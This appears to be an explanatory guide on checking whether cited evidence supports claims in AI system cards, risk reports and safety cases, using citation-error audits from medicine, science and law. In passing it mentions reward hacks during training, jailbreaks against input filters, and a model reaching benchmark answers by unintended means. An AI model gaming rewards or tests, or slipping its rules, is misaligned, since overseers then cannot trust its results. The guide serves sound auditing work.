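# Checking That Cited Evidence Supports the Claims in AI Safety Documents

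## What it means for a source to support a claim

Citation checking means comparing a claim with the evidence its author cites for it. In AI safety, the claims are about how dangerous AI models are and how well safeguards control them, and most readers cannot repeat the tests behind these claims. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long, but Anthropic, the model's developer, made the model available only to a limited set of partners. Anyone else who wants to check the card's conclusions has to rely on its text and the evidence it refers to.

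### Four kinds of document

A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The form comes from a 2019 proposal for short documents with set headings such as "Intended Use". *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) notes that the readers are often developers who need to know whether they can build on a model and still comply with laws and standards. The largest developers now publish much longer documents. In the Mythos Preview card, for example, Anthropic reports trials of how much the model helps with virology, a survey of its staff and assessments by outside groups, and explains why it held the model back from general release.

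A risk report is a developer's periodic document arguing how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic piloted the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models as very low, but not fully negligible. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, on a schedule separate from model releases. Internal specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and use it to decide on deployment. At least 200 employees get the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

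A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer usually writes it, and a regulator or another reviewer decides whether it is convincing. Much of the reviewer's work is looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim could be false or its evidence could fail to support it. Anthropic comes close to asking for safety cases across the industry. It recommends that developers of highly capable models make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow, and that third parties judge which arguments are adequate.

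A mitigation page is a web page or catalogue entry that describes a safeguard and states, with references, how well it works. For example, OpenAI reports on its GPT-6 Astra safety page that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as a comparison model, Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Customers choosing a model and engineers looking for safeguards to copy may rely on such pages.

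All four draw on much the same evidence. Papers by outside researchers are the most familiar kind and the easiest to check. The developer's own tests are harder to check, partly because their results depend on elicitation, the use of tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out everything a model can do. Staff surveys can be surprisingly important. Anthropic's case in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The case also relied on unpublished material, some of which METR saw. The documents also cite one another. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic refers readers to the August 2026 Risk Report for the reasons behind its view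 of alignment risk.

A developer may publish a result without describing the conditions that produced it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and third parties on the context they gave, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. These scores measure reporting, so a well-run test can still score badly. But a checker who doesn't know what access the evaluators had will struggle to say what their result supports.

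### Support, relevance, scope and strength

A source supports a claim if a careful reader of the source would accept the claim at its stated scope and strength. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives a more formal definition for text from language models. A sentence *s*, read as of time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

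The test works only on a sentence that stands on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, so Rashkin and colleagues first expand it to say that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) then supports the sentence without stating his age, because the reader can calculate it. Many sentences in safety documents need the same treatment. "It refused almost all such requests" means little until the checker specifies the model version and the requests. The date can also change the claim. Anthropic called Mythos Preview "our most capable frontier model to date" in April 2026, and an author who repeats the phrase in December without that date is making a different claim.

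Published instructions differ on how much of a sentence the source must support. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of tracing summaries back to their sources, annotators mark a passage as support if it backs "some or all" of the information in a statement. The strictest instructions in *AttributionBench* (2024), written for language models acting as judges, require direct and explicit backing for every component, and count a claim as unsupported if the link needs significant interpretation. The lenient rule may be good enough for finding where a summary came from, but in a safety document it would accept "we tested the filter, and it holds against expert attackers" on the basis of a passage that reports only that a test took place. The strict rule is the right one for safety documents, with room for simple arithmetic. It is also worth having annotators judge separately whether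 the passage refutes the statement, as *Where did you get that?* does, because a passage can back half a sentence and contradict the rest.

A source is relevant to a claim if it deals with the same subject, which is a much weaker relation than support. A paper on how attackers get past content filters is relevant to "our filter stops attackers" but doesn't support it. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) quotes a definition from medical research that treats a reference as a major error if it contradicts the author's assertion, fails to substantiate it or is irrelevant to it. The paper also notes that when an author writes that psychiatrists have long debated some question, raters tend to accept references that are merely examples of the debate, though strictly the sentence needs a source about the debate. That leniency seems fair for background remarks.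 It would be a mistake to extend it to "many studies show", where a few examples can hide a larger number of studies that found the opposite.

A claim's scope includes the model, the people or prompts, and the setting it applies to, and a single word can change it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 restated an earlier commitment as applying to "all future models" above a certain capability, but the original wording was "all future frontier models". Anthropic restored the missing word a few days later. A larger slip concerned the automated monitoring of a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it learns from rewards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) first said, on 7 April 2026, that this monitoring had been run on "a diverse set" of realistic reward hacks, which are tricks that earn the reward without doing the task. The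 version revised three days later referred instead to "a key component" of the monitoring and dropped the word "diverse". The first version had implied that the whole system was tested, when only part of it was.

The strength of a claim is how far it commits its author: that something may happen, that it does happen, or that the evidence rules it out. A source can support a weaker claim but not a stronger one, as the 16-person survey at Anthropic shows. One question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every respondent chose it, the survey would support the claim that staff thought this less likely than not. It would not support "very unlikely", because someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone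 who put it at 1%. METR objected to the question for this reason.

### How a citation fails

The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The work does not exist. | A card cites a 2024 paper on filter testing that nobody ever wrote. |
| Bibliographic error | The source exists, but a detail such as author, year or title is wrong. | The reference list dates a 2024 paper to 2023. |
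| Misattribution | The author credits a finding, quotation or result to the wrong source, author or model. | A table lists the older model's refusal rate under the newer model's name. |
| Quotation error | The content of the claim does not match the source. The error is major if the source fails to support the claim, minor if the slip leaves the claim standing. | Major: a developer cites a study for "the filter stops most attacks" when the filter in the study missed most of them. Minor: 212 testers become 221. |
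| Overclaim | The claim is broader or more certain than its evidence allows. | A test in English becomes "works in every language". |
| Secondary citation | The author cites a work that only reports a finding made elsewhere, as if it were the origin. | A risk report cites a news article for the result of a university experiment. |
| Citation drift | The claim's meaning changes as one document after another repeats it. | "Cut attacks in one trial" becomes "cuts attacks", then "prevents attacks". |
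| Changed source | The publisher alters the source after someone has cited it. | A card cites a score of 81%, which the test's owners later correct to 74%. |

The categories overlap. An overclaim that goes beyond a cited paper is also a quotation error, and citation drift often starts with a secondary citation, because the author never sees the original wording. Jergas and Baethge found that researchers also count errors differently, with some treating secondary citations as minor quotation errors and others leaving them out. Jergas and Baethge excluded references too faulty to trace, so a count using their method would miss fabricated references.

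Some of these failures appear in developers' own lists of corrections. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had credited to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, several figures were labeled with the wrong model's name for two days. Other corrections involve sources that changed. Anthropic had to correct its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top single-agent score on BrowseComp, a web-search test, fell from 74.72% to 74.01% after better screening caught nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means, so a citation of the earlier figure that was accurate when written no longer matches the card.

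Most of these slips did little harm. The harm depends more on where a failure occurs than on what kind of failure it is. A critical claim is one whose failure would change the document's conclusion. Slightly overstating a critical claim matters more than getting a dozen years wrong in the reference list.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer writes in a system card: "Our input filter blocks 96% of jailbreak attempts." A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. The card cites an internal test report, and the relevant passage (all of this is invented) reads:

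> We ran the March version of the filter on 500 English jailbreak prompts that our contractors had written. It blocked 480. We did not test other languages, or attackers who try again after a block.

The percentage is right, since 480 out of 500 is 96%. The sentence is still an overclaim, because it extends the result to every version of the filter and to every attempt by anyone. Three rewordings might come back from the card's authors:

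1. "Our input filter blocks 96% of English jailbreak attempts."
2. "Our tests rule out jailbreaks as a practical route to harmful answers."
3. "In a test with 500 English prompts by contractors, one attempt each, the March version of the filter blocked 96%."

Only number 3 has support. Number 1 corrects the language but not the rest of the scope, since real attackers may write better prompts than the contractors did and can try again. Number 2 also fails on strength, because it replaces a measured rate, in which 20 prompts got through, with a claim that the route is closed. The passage contains nothing about whether the answers to those 20 prompts were harmful. A checker can trace every component of number 3 to the passage, and the only inference is a division.

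The checker would record the outcome in a claim register, a table with one row per claim that lists the claim's exact wording, the evidence cited, the passage relied on, the verdict and the checker's name. The original sentence would be marked unsupported. The filter may still block 96% of attempts in real-world use, because the verdict only concerns whether the cited evidence supports the claim.

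### Support and truth

In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement mostly on evidence from outside the report: its own evaluations of the model, and months of public use without credible accounts of the model automating any key field of research. METR rated the presentation of the evidence, the reasoning and its own agreement separately. On the central conclusion, it marked the reasoning as having significant issues but still marked that it agreed.

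One of METR's objections is a good example of a defeater. Anthropic followed up with the five of 16 respondents whose first answers had implied a more capable model, and people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation with their employer than on a form. METR had no reason to think that this pressure was strong, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic also misstated the result. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR proposed wording that counted fifteen answers and one non-answer, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

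A source can also fully support a claim that is false, and checking for support will not catch the error. In the first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stated that it had trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of reasoning puzzles. It had in fact trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. When Anthropic corrected the statement, it also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set on which it had not trained. An author who cited the first version for the training data would have had complete support for a false statement. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to separate measures for this kind of reason. A checker who suspects that the source itself is wrong has to examine the data or ask the people who ran the test.

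## How often citations fail in science and law

Medical researchers have counted citation errors since the 1980s, and their counts are a good starting point for checking AI safety documents. People who know the field take a sample of citations from published articles, open each cited source and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In this literature, a "quotation" is any statement that cites a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words, and a "reference" is an entry in the list at the end. An article can quote the same reference several times, which greatly affects the error counts.

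### Error rates in medicine

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had checked 32,074 quotations or references. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors made up 8.0% of quotations, minor errors 7.8% and secondary citations 5.3%. These add up to more than 16.9% because they come from different sets of studies; for example, only 18 of the 46 reported secondary citations.

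An early study found a major error in a paper that said immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor error from the same study, "42 patients" should have been 42 abscesses in 40 patients. At least in psychiatry, most errors mattered to the paper they appeared in. Baethge reported in 2020 that 21% of wrong quotations were of high importance to the paper's message, 74% were of intermediate importance, and 5% were negligible. Fabricated references are far rarer than these errors, at roughly one in 24,000 biomedical references according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

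The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, or in the last ten years. Baethge and Jergas also found little that would help a reader decide which articles to distrust. Surgical journals had about the same total error rate as others, and most studies found no link between the error rate and the length of the reference list. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite them, did only slightly better.

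Error rates differ widely between studies. Besides the confidence interval for the average, Baethge and Jergas give a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the error rate of a new study of the same kind would probably fall. It runs from 5% to 46% for all errors and from 2% to 26% for major errors alone. In a document with 50 citations, the average rate would mean four major errors, but one to 13 would be consistent with the past studies.

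### How the counting changes the rate

In 2015 Jergas and Baethge put the error rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. Almost all of the fall to 16.9% comes from a change in how the rate is calculated. When they applied the newer method to the 28 older studies, the rate was 17.0%.

Many studies sample references from the list at the end of an article, look up the sentences that cite them, and divide the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. This inflates the error rate because an article may cite one reference several times. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) argues that the result is not a true percentage. In the 15 studies it reanalysed, raters had found 804 errors for 3,337 references, or 24.1%. The articles quoted those references an estimated 5,535 times, so the error rate per quotation was 14.5% (95% interval 10.5% to 18.6%).

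One of the 15 studies, on dermatology articles from 1992, gives enough detail to show the effect within a single sample. It covered 240 references and 392 quotations. The raters found 34 major errors, 36 minor errors and 13 secondary citations, which a researcher could report in at least six ways:

| Errors counted | Per quotation | Per reference |
|---|---|---|
| Major only | 8.7% | 14.2% |
| Major and minor | 17.9% | 29.2% |
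| Major, minor and secondary citations | 21.2% | 34.6% |

The same articles have been described as having 9% of their citations wrong and as having 35% wrong, and a reader who saw the two figures separately would be unlikely to guess that.

The newer figures also have a weakness, because they rest partly on estimated numbers of quotations. Ten of Mogull's 15 studies had not reported how many quotations they covered, so Mogull multiplied their reference counts by 1.66, the average number of quotations per reference in four studies that had. Baethge and Jergas made a similar estimate for 22 of their 46 studies. These estimates probably make the error rate too low, because several of the studies recorded only one quotation per reference, often the worst one, and enlarging the denominator counts all the others as correct. Mogull suspected instead that picking the worst error had made the rate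 slightly too high. But in Baethge and Jergas's data, studies with an estimated denominator had an average error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the rest, which fits better with the estimates making the rate too low. Baethge and Jergas also think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high.

Including secondary citations usually changes the error rate less than the choice of denominator does. Mogull removed them where the data allowed and reported them separately, at 10.4%, because the original studies had not evaluated whether their content was accurate. Baethge and Jergas included them in the total. Leaving them out of the 2015 review would have lowered its rate from 25.4% to 21.5%. For safety documents, it makes sense to record them separately, as Mogull did, because such a citation may still describe the original finding correctly, and a checker can find out only by opening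 the original paper.

### Audits in other sciences

Citation errors are about as common outside medicine, although the mix differs. In *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (2020), Smith and Cumberledge checked 250 randomly chosen citations from five prestigious journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, and judged 25% to be faulty. About half of the faulty citations, or 12.9% of all the citations according to Times Higher Education, accompanied statements that no outside source could have supported, a category that most audits don't have. For example, researchers might write only that they had used the methods of an earlier paper, and a reader of that paper could not tell whether they had changed anything. The same problem arises in system cards when a developer cites a benchmark's paper for how the developer ran the benchmark. The paper describes how the benchmark's creators ran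 it, and the developer may have run it differently.

In *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (2024), Cobb, Crumly and colleagues compared 3,347 citing claims from 89 articles in eight top psychology journals with the original findings. They judged that 81.2% of the claims were accurate, 9.3% left out important nuances, and 9.5% completely mischaracterised the research. Accuracy did not vary with the first author's seniority or the number of authors.

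*Cognitive biases and research miscitations*, a review of more than 1,400 papers, reports a much higher figure of 44.8%. It attributes some errors to memory, because authors who want to cite correctly may remember only the gist of a paper or confuse one source with another.

All these audits rely on outside raters, who may themselves misread a specialist paper. For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) instead surveyed researchers whose work had been cited. They sent 127,928 invitations and got 2,648 replies. Each respondent saw a real paragraph citing one of their own articles, and 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The rate did not differ significantly between disciplines, and they suggest that much of the variation between earlier studies came from those studies' methods. The response rate was only about 2%, so the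 respondents may not be typical.

When asked how far their article supported the statement, 62.4% of respondents chose "fully supports", 29.5% chose "partially supports", and 8.1% said that it was unrelated to the statement or contradicted it. The failure rate in this sample is therefore 8% if citations fail only when the source is unrelated to the claim or contradicts it, 17% if the source's author must find the citation appropriate, and 38% if the source must support the whole statement. The strict rule for safety documents, which requires the source to support every component of a claim, is closest to the 38% rule. A checker who applies it will probably mark many more citations as failures than the medical averages suggest.

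The same survey suggests that errors are more common in citations of background elements. When a citation concerned a central element of the article, 83.2% of respondents found it appropriate, compared with 38.7% when it concerned a background element.

### Government reports and court briefs

Developers write risk reports and safety cases to justify a conclusion, so journal articles may be a poor comparison. A closer comparison is the *Make America Healthy Again Report*, a US government document on children's health. Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues, in *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, audited its 154 citations to peer-reviewed empirical studies. Two raters coded each citation independently, discussed any disagreements, and chose the less critical code if they still disagreed. Even so, they rated only 48.7% of the citations accurate, with 31.2% partially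 accurate and 20.1% inaccurate.

One inaccurate citation concerned removing the tonsils and adenoids of children with sleep apnea. According to the government report, this "conferred no benefit in trials", but the cited trial had found improvements in symptoms, behaviour and overall health. A partially accurate citation supported a complaint that food safety rules burden small producers, but the report did not mention that the study was about the Romanian meat industry. The equivalent in a safety document would be supporting a claim about a developer's newest model with a test of another developer's model.

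Harsh raters are unlikely to explain the whole result. Marcus and colleagues had earlier audited briefs that the American Psychological Association wrote to explain research findings to the US Supreme Court and other courts. They rated 20.3% of the citations in those briefs partially accurate and only 6.9% inaccurate.

*Citation accuracy, misinformation, and harmless error* (2025), a commentary on that audit, disputes how Marcus and colleagues coded the 16 briefs and argues that most of the errors probably had little effect on court decisions. An error rate can't show whether the errors affected decisions, because it gives a background citation the same weight as one on which the argument depends. A checker can avoid this problem by reporting errors in critical claims separately.

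The next table compares the main audits. Serious errors are those the raters called major, inaccurate, unsubstantiated or unrelated, and lesser errors are partial support, missing nuance and small mistakes. The percentages for Mogull are per quotation.

| Audit | Material | Serious errors | Lesser errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Medical literature, 46 studies | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Mogull | Medical research articles, 15 studies | 9.4% | 5.1% |
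| Smith and Cumberledge | Five general science journals | 8.5%, plus 12.9% impossible to substantiate | 3.6% |
| Cobb and colleagues | Eight psychology journals | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Wakeling and colleagues | All disciplines, judged by the cited authors | 8.1% | 29.5% |
| Marcus and colleagues | Psychologists' court briefs | 6.9% | 20.3% |
| Marcus and colleagues | *Make America Healthy Again Report* | 20.1% | 31.2% |

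Serious errors fall between about 7% and 10% in every row except the government report, excluding citations that were impossible to substantiate. Lesser errors range from under 4% to over 30%, and much of that spread is probably due to raters classifying errors differently. Researchers measure agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.73, which is good, in the seven medical studies that reported it, but it was only 0.26 in the one study in the 2015 review that looked at minor errors separately. A checker can therefore trust a published rate of serious errors more than a published total.

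### When a cited case is no longer good law

The audit of court briefs covered citations to psychological research, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers misdescribe cases. A brief may also describe a case accurately but cite it after a later court has overruled it, a problem that is less common in science. Lawyers check for this with citators, commercial services that list the later decisions citing a case and flag those that treat it negatively.

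In 2018, Paul Hellyer compared three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, on 357 pairs of cases in which one case cited the other and at least one service had labelled the treatment negative. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. According to a notice on beSpacific, all three services labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the pairs. Niedringhaus (2019), in *Is it a “Good” Case?*, called it "stunning" that a lawyer's results should depend mainly on the choice of service. The vendors' advertising doesn't mention this, and the product page for Shepard's, as quoted in the version of the review on LLRX, tells lawyers to use it "and be sure".

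The 85% disagreement rate covers only pairs that at least one service had flagged. Hellyer's sample leaves out the many pairs that all three treated as harmless. It also leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed, so the true miss rates could be higher. For AI documents, the nearest equivalent to negative treatment is a correction that a publisher makes after someone has cited the source, as happened with the BrowseComp score in one of Anthropic's system cards. Professional legal services miss a third of negative treatments, so the absence of an alert does not prove that a source still stands.

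### Applying these rates to system cards

Few of these rates come from random samples. Only one of Mogull's 15 studies chose its journals at random, and the choice of journals can greatly affect the error rate. Two studies of orthopaedic journals used very similar methods but found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. Their rates were close in the two journals that both covered (22.8% and 20.0% in one, 15.8% and 16.2% in the other), so Mogull concluded that the gap might come from the other journals in each sample.

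Studies of how a single source is cited are even less representative, because researchers often pick a source they have already seen misquoted. Wakeling and colleagues describe one such study, which examined citations of a commentary criticising a scale for judging the quality of medical studies. In systematic reviews, 98% of the indirect quotations of this commentary presented it as supporting the scale. Baethge and Jergas excluded single-source studies because they were concerned about selection bias.

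Judging support is also difficult in ways that a kappa may not show. In a paper about quotation errors, Wakeling and colleagues write that, according to Mogull, some studies base their error rate on "the number of articles found to have at least one citation error". Mogull distinguished between references and quotations. The sentence is only loosely worded if "articles" means the cited articles, but it is a quotation error if the word means the citing articles, so two careful raters could easily code it differently.

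Nobody appears to have published a comparable human audit of AI system cards, though there is one of an AI safety wiki. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not sample citations to estimate an error rate. One in twelve is a reasonable first guess for the rate of serious errors where a card cites published papers. The guess doesn't extend to citations of the developer's own tests and surveys, because the raters in these audits could open the sources they checked.

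## Listing the claims and choosing which to check

To find the roughly one citation in twelve that has a serious error, a checker lists the document's claims in a claim register and then decides which rows to check. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, does something similar with its own drafts. According to GAO's *the rigorous process for producing fact based information* (2019), the team behind a report links every sentence to its evidence. An analyst from outside the team then opens each link and gives the sentence a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Someone checking a system card from outside also has to make the links, using only the published text and its references.

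### From sentences to rows

Take this passage from an invented system card for a model called Larch:

> Larch refused 388 of 400 requests for help with making pathogens (Appendix C). Two biosecurity experts reviewed the 12 answers it gave and found only textbook material (Appendix D). This matches the results of an outside study of smaller models (reference 14). We repeat these tests after every update. Larch therefore adds no meaningful risk in this area.

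The last sentence is the conclusion, so it goes at the head of the register. The rest becomes five rows:

| Row | Exact wording, with restored context in brackets | Evidence cited | Passage relied on | Critical? | Verdict | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Larch refused 388 of 400 requests for help with making pathogens" | Appendix C | "388 refusals, 12 answers" | Yes | Supported | RM |
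| 2 | "Two biosecurity experts reviewed the 12 answers it [Larch] gave" | Appendix D | "Both reviewers read all 12 answers." | Yes | Supported | RM |
| 3 | "[The two experts] found only textbook material [in the 12 answers]" | Appendix D | "Reviewer B thought that answer 7 went beyond the textbooks." | Yes | Unsupported | RM |
| 4 | "[The experts' finding] matches the results of an outside study of smaller models" | Reference 14 | "No answer went beyond standard textbooks." | No | Supported | TK |
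| 5 | "We repeat these tests after every update" | None | None | No | No evidence cited | TK |

The second sentence takes up three rows because parts of it can be true while another part is false. A checker who gave the whole sentence one verdict might pass it because two of its three parts are supported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people do this when they label machine-written summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source. Five language models judged the same summaries sentence by sentence. In four collections, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had passed. An annotator compared 78 of the flagged sentences with the source documents and found that 61 were unsupported. People had also passed some single sentences that contained unsupported parts.

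Splitting can introduce errors. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes four types of mistake that language models make when they split text: leaving out context, producing vague fragments, splitting too finely and changing the meaning. The links between facts are easy to lose. Suppose a developer writes that jailbreaks fell because it added a filter. "Jailbreaks fell" and "the developer added a filter" can both be true even if the filter made no difference, so the causal claim needs its own row.

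A fragment can also seem complete when it lacks context it needs. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. The fragment "John Smith supports government regulations" omits the topic, so a checker who finds Smith opposing regulation in healthcare could mark it false, although the original sentence was true. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore count context as missing only if adding it would change the verdict. Their splitting tool, Claimify, puts inferred words in square brackets, as in the table above, because they are less reliable than the author's own.

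Claimify discards a sentence if it has two plausible readings and the surrounding text doesn't show which is right. When checking a safety document, it is better to keep the sentence, record both readings and ask the developer which one they meant.

The register has to give the exact wording of each claim because a verdict applies only to the text that the checker read. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, but the "ready" message stays in the agent's memory. A verdict on a system card can go out of date in the same way when the developer revises the card, so the register should also record the document's version and date.

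### Recording the evidence

Filling in the passage column takes the most work, but if the register names only a 40-page appendix, the next checker has to search it again. Some experimental evidence supports matching each claim to its own passage, although it comes from language models. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. A model judged the smaller claims, with some mistakes, and then used those verdicts to judge the rumours. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.60 when each smaller claim came with its own passage and 0.43 when each came with all the articles about the rumour.

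Keeping such a record doesn't require much training. In *Adding a simple log to in-text citations to strengthen information literacy*, Tamas and Kamminga (2026) asked 32 groups of master's students to submit a spreadsheet with their reports. It had columns for the sentence in the report, the name of the source file and the supporting statement, and the students had to attach the files. Every group filled in the table. The faults were mostly practical. Four groups gave web links instead of files, and many of the PDFs were unreadable. Students also often cited figures and tables, which the checking script could not handle reliably. A checker can avoid most of these problems by saving a copy of each source and writing out in words any value read from a chart.

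If the evidence is an evaluation, the row should also include some of the context that Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to report, such as whether the test covered the model alone or the model with tools, and what changes to the model would make the result obsolete.

If a checker knows of evidence for a claim labelled "No evidence cited", such as the one in row 5, they can note it but should mark it as their own addition, because the card's readers don't have it. Evidence that the developer cites but doesn't publish needs a different label, such as "not available".

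### How the unit changes the error rate

The Larch passage contains one error, and the error rate depends on what the checker counts. The rate is 50% for the two sentences that cite evidence, 33% for the three citations, and 25% for the four rows with evidence.

Even people who agree to count single facts can get very different totals. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitting methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, and got between about 7,400 and 27,700 claims. Some of the gap comes from differences in what counts as a claim. The method that produced the most claims extracted at least one from nearly every sentence, including almost all of those in which human annotators had found nothing to check. The method that produced the fewest claims missed 44% of the checkable details.

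Qualifiers cause a similar problem. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If only the year is wrong, a method that treats the sentence as one claim gives it zero. *TriQua* scores the population, the year and the exclusion separately, so the sentence gets two out of three. Partial credit is reasonable for comparing the accuracy of language models, but in a safety document it could hide an overclaim. "The filter blocks 96% of attacks in every language" would get a decent score even if the developer had tested only English. It is safer to keep a qualifier in the same row as the fact it limits, fail the row if either lacks support, and note which part failed.

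This also keeps the checker from splitting claims too finely. Hu and colleagues found that a fairly strong checking model was right 80% of the time on whole claims from Wikipedia, but 71% of the time after a method had split each claim into about four pieces. Both percentages give equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. The same splitting slightly improved a weaker model's results. Probably no single size is best for every checker, so anyone who publishes an error rate should say what they counted as one claim.

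### Finding the critical claims

To find the critical claims, the checker asks, for each row of the register, whether the conclusion would still hold if that row were false. Rows 1 to 3 are critical because Larch's developer could not conclude much if the model had answered half of the requests, or if nobody had read the answers. Row 4 isn't critical, because the developer's own tests would still support the conclusion without the outside study. Row 5 isn't critical for the version tested, but it would become critical if the developer used the card to justify releasing an updated model.

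Critical claims are sometimes in unexpected places. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the claims about how 16 employees had answered a survey were critical because the case on automated research rested mainly on them. The BrowseComp score that Anthropic later corrected was far more prominent than most survey details, but no safety conclusion depended on it.

Considering one row at a time can miss a weakness that several rows share. Two tests may each look dispensable because the other would still support the conclusion, but if the same contractor wrote the prompts for both, one mistake could undermine both. The checker should therefore also ask what support would remain if a given source, such as an appendix, were wrong. In a safety case, the developer may already have diagrammed these dependencies.

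Some critical claims don't appear in the text. The conclusion about Larch depends on the 400 requests resembling what a determined attacker would ask, but that claim appears nowhere in the card. Auditors of company accounts have the same difficulty with missing entries. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, warns that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to sample from a source where the omitted items would appear, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. For a system card, that source could be the developer's list of dangerous capabilities or the full results in an appendix. Unstated assumptions are common in this field. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, eight said nothing about their assumptions. The checker should add a row for any missing assumption that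 the conclusion needs and mark it "unstated".

### Sampling the rest

A long system card can yield far more rows than one person can check. Under the auditing standard, auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one where a single misstatement could exceed the total error they will tolerate, and they sample from the others. Someone checking a register can likewise check all the critical claims and a random sample of the rest.

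Suppose that 8% of a document's citations have major errors, which is the average in medical journals. The probability that 30 randomly chosen citations are all free of major errors is then 0.92^30, or about 8%, so a sample of 30 includes at least one major error about 92% of the time. This formula assumes that the document has a very large number of citations. If it has 200, 16 of them with major errors, the probability is 93%.

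The 8% is the error rate per citation, and the rate per row may differ. If each citation covers two rows and a bad citation usually affects only one of them, about 4% of rows contain an error. A sample of 30 rows would then include an error only about 71% of the time.

If the sample turns up nothing, the checker can calculate how high the error rate might still be. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time. For 30 citations:

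(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding from such a trial that the drug is harmless. Drug safety specialists also use a shortcut, the "rule of 3", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives as 3 divided by the sample size, or 10% here. Either way, the bound is above the 8% average, so a clean sample of 30 can't show that a document is better than a typical medical article. Larger samples help, but slowly:

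| Citations sampled | Chance of finding a major error if 8% have one | Upper bound if none found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 92% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 99% | 4.9% |
| 150 | Over 99.9% | 2.0% |

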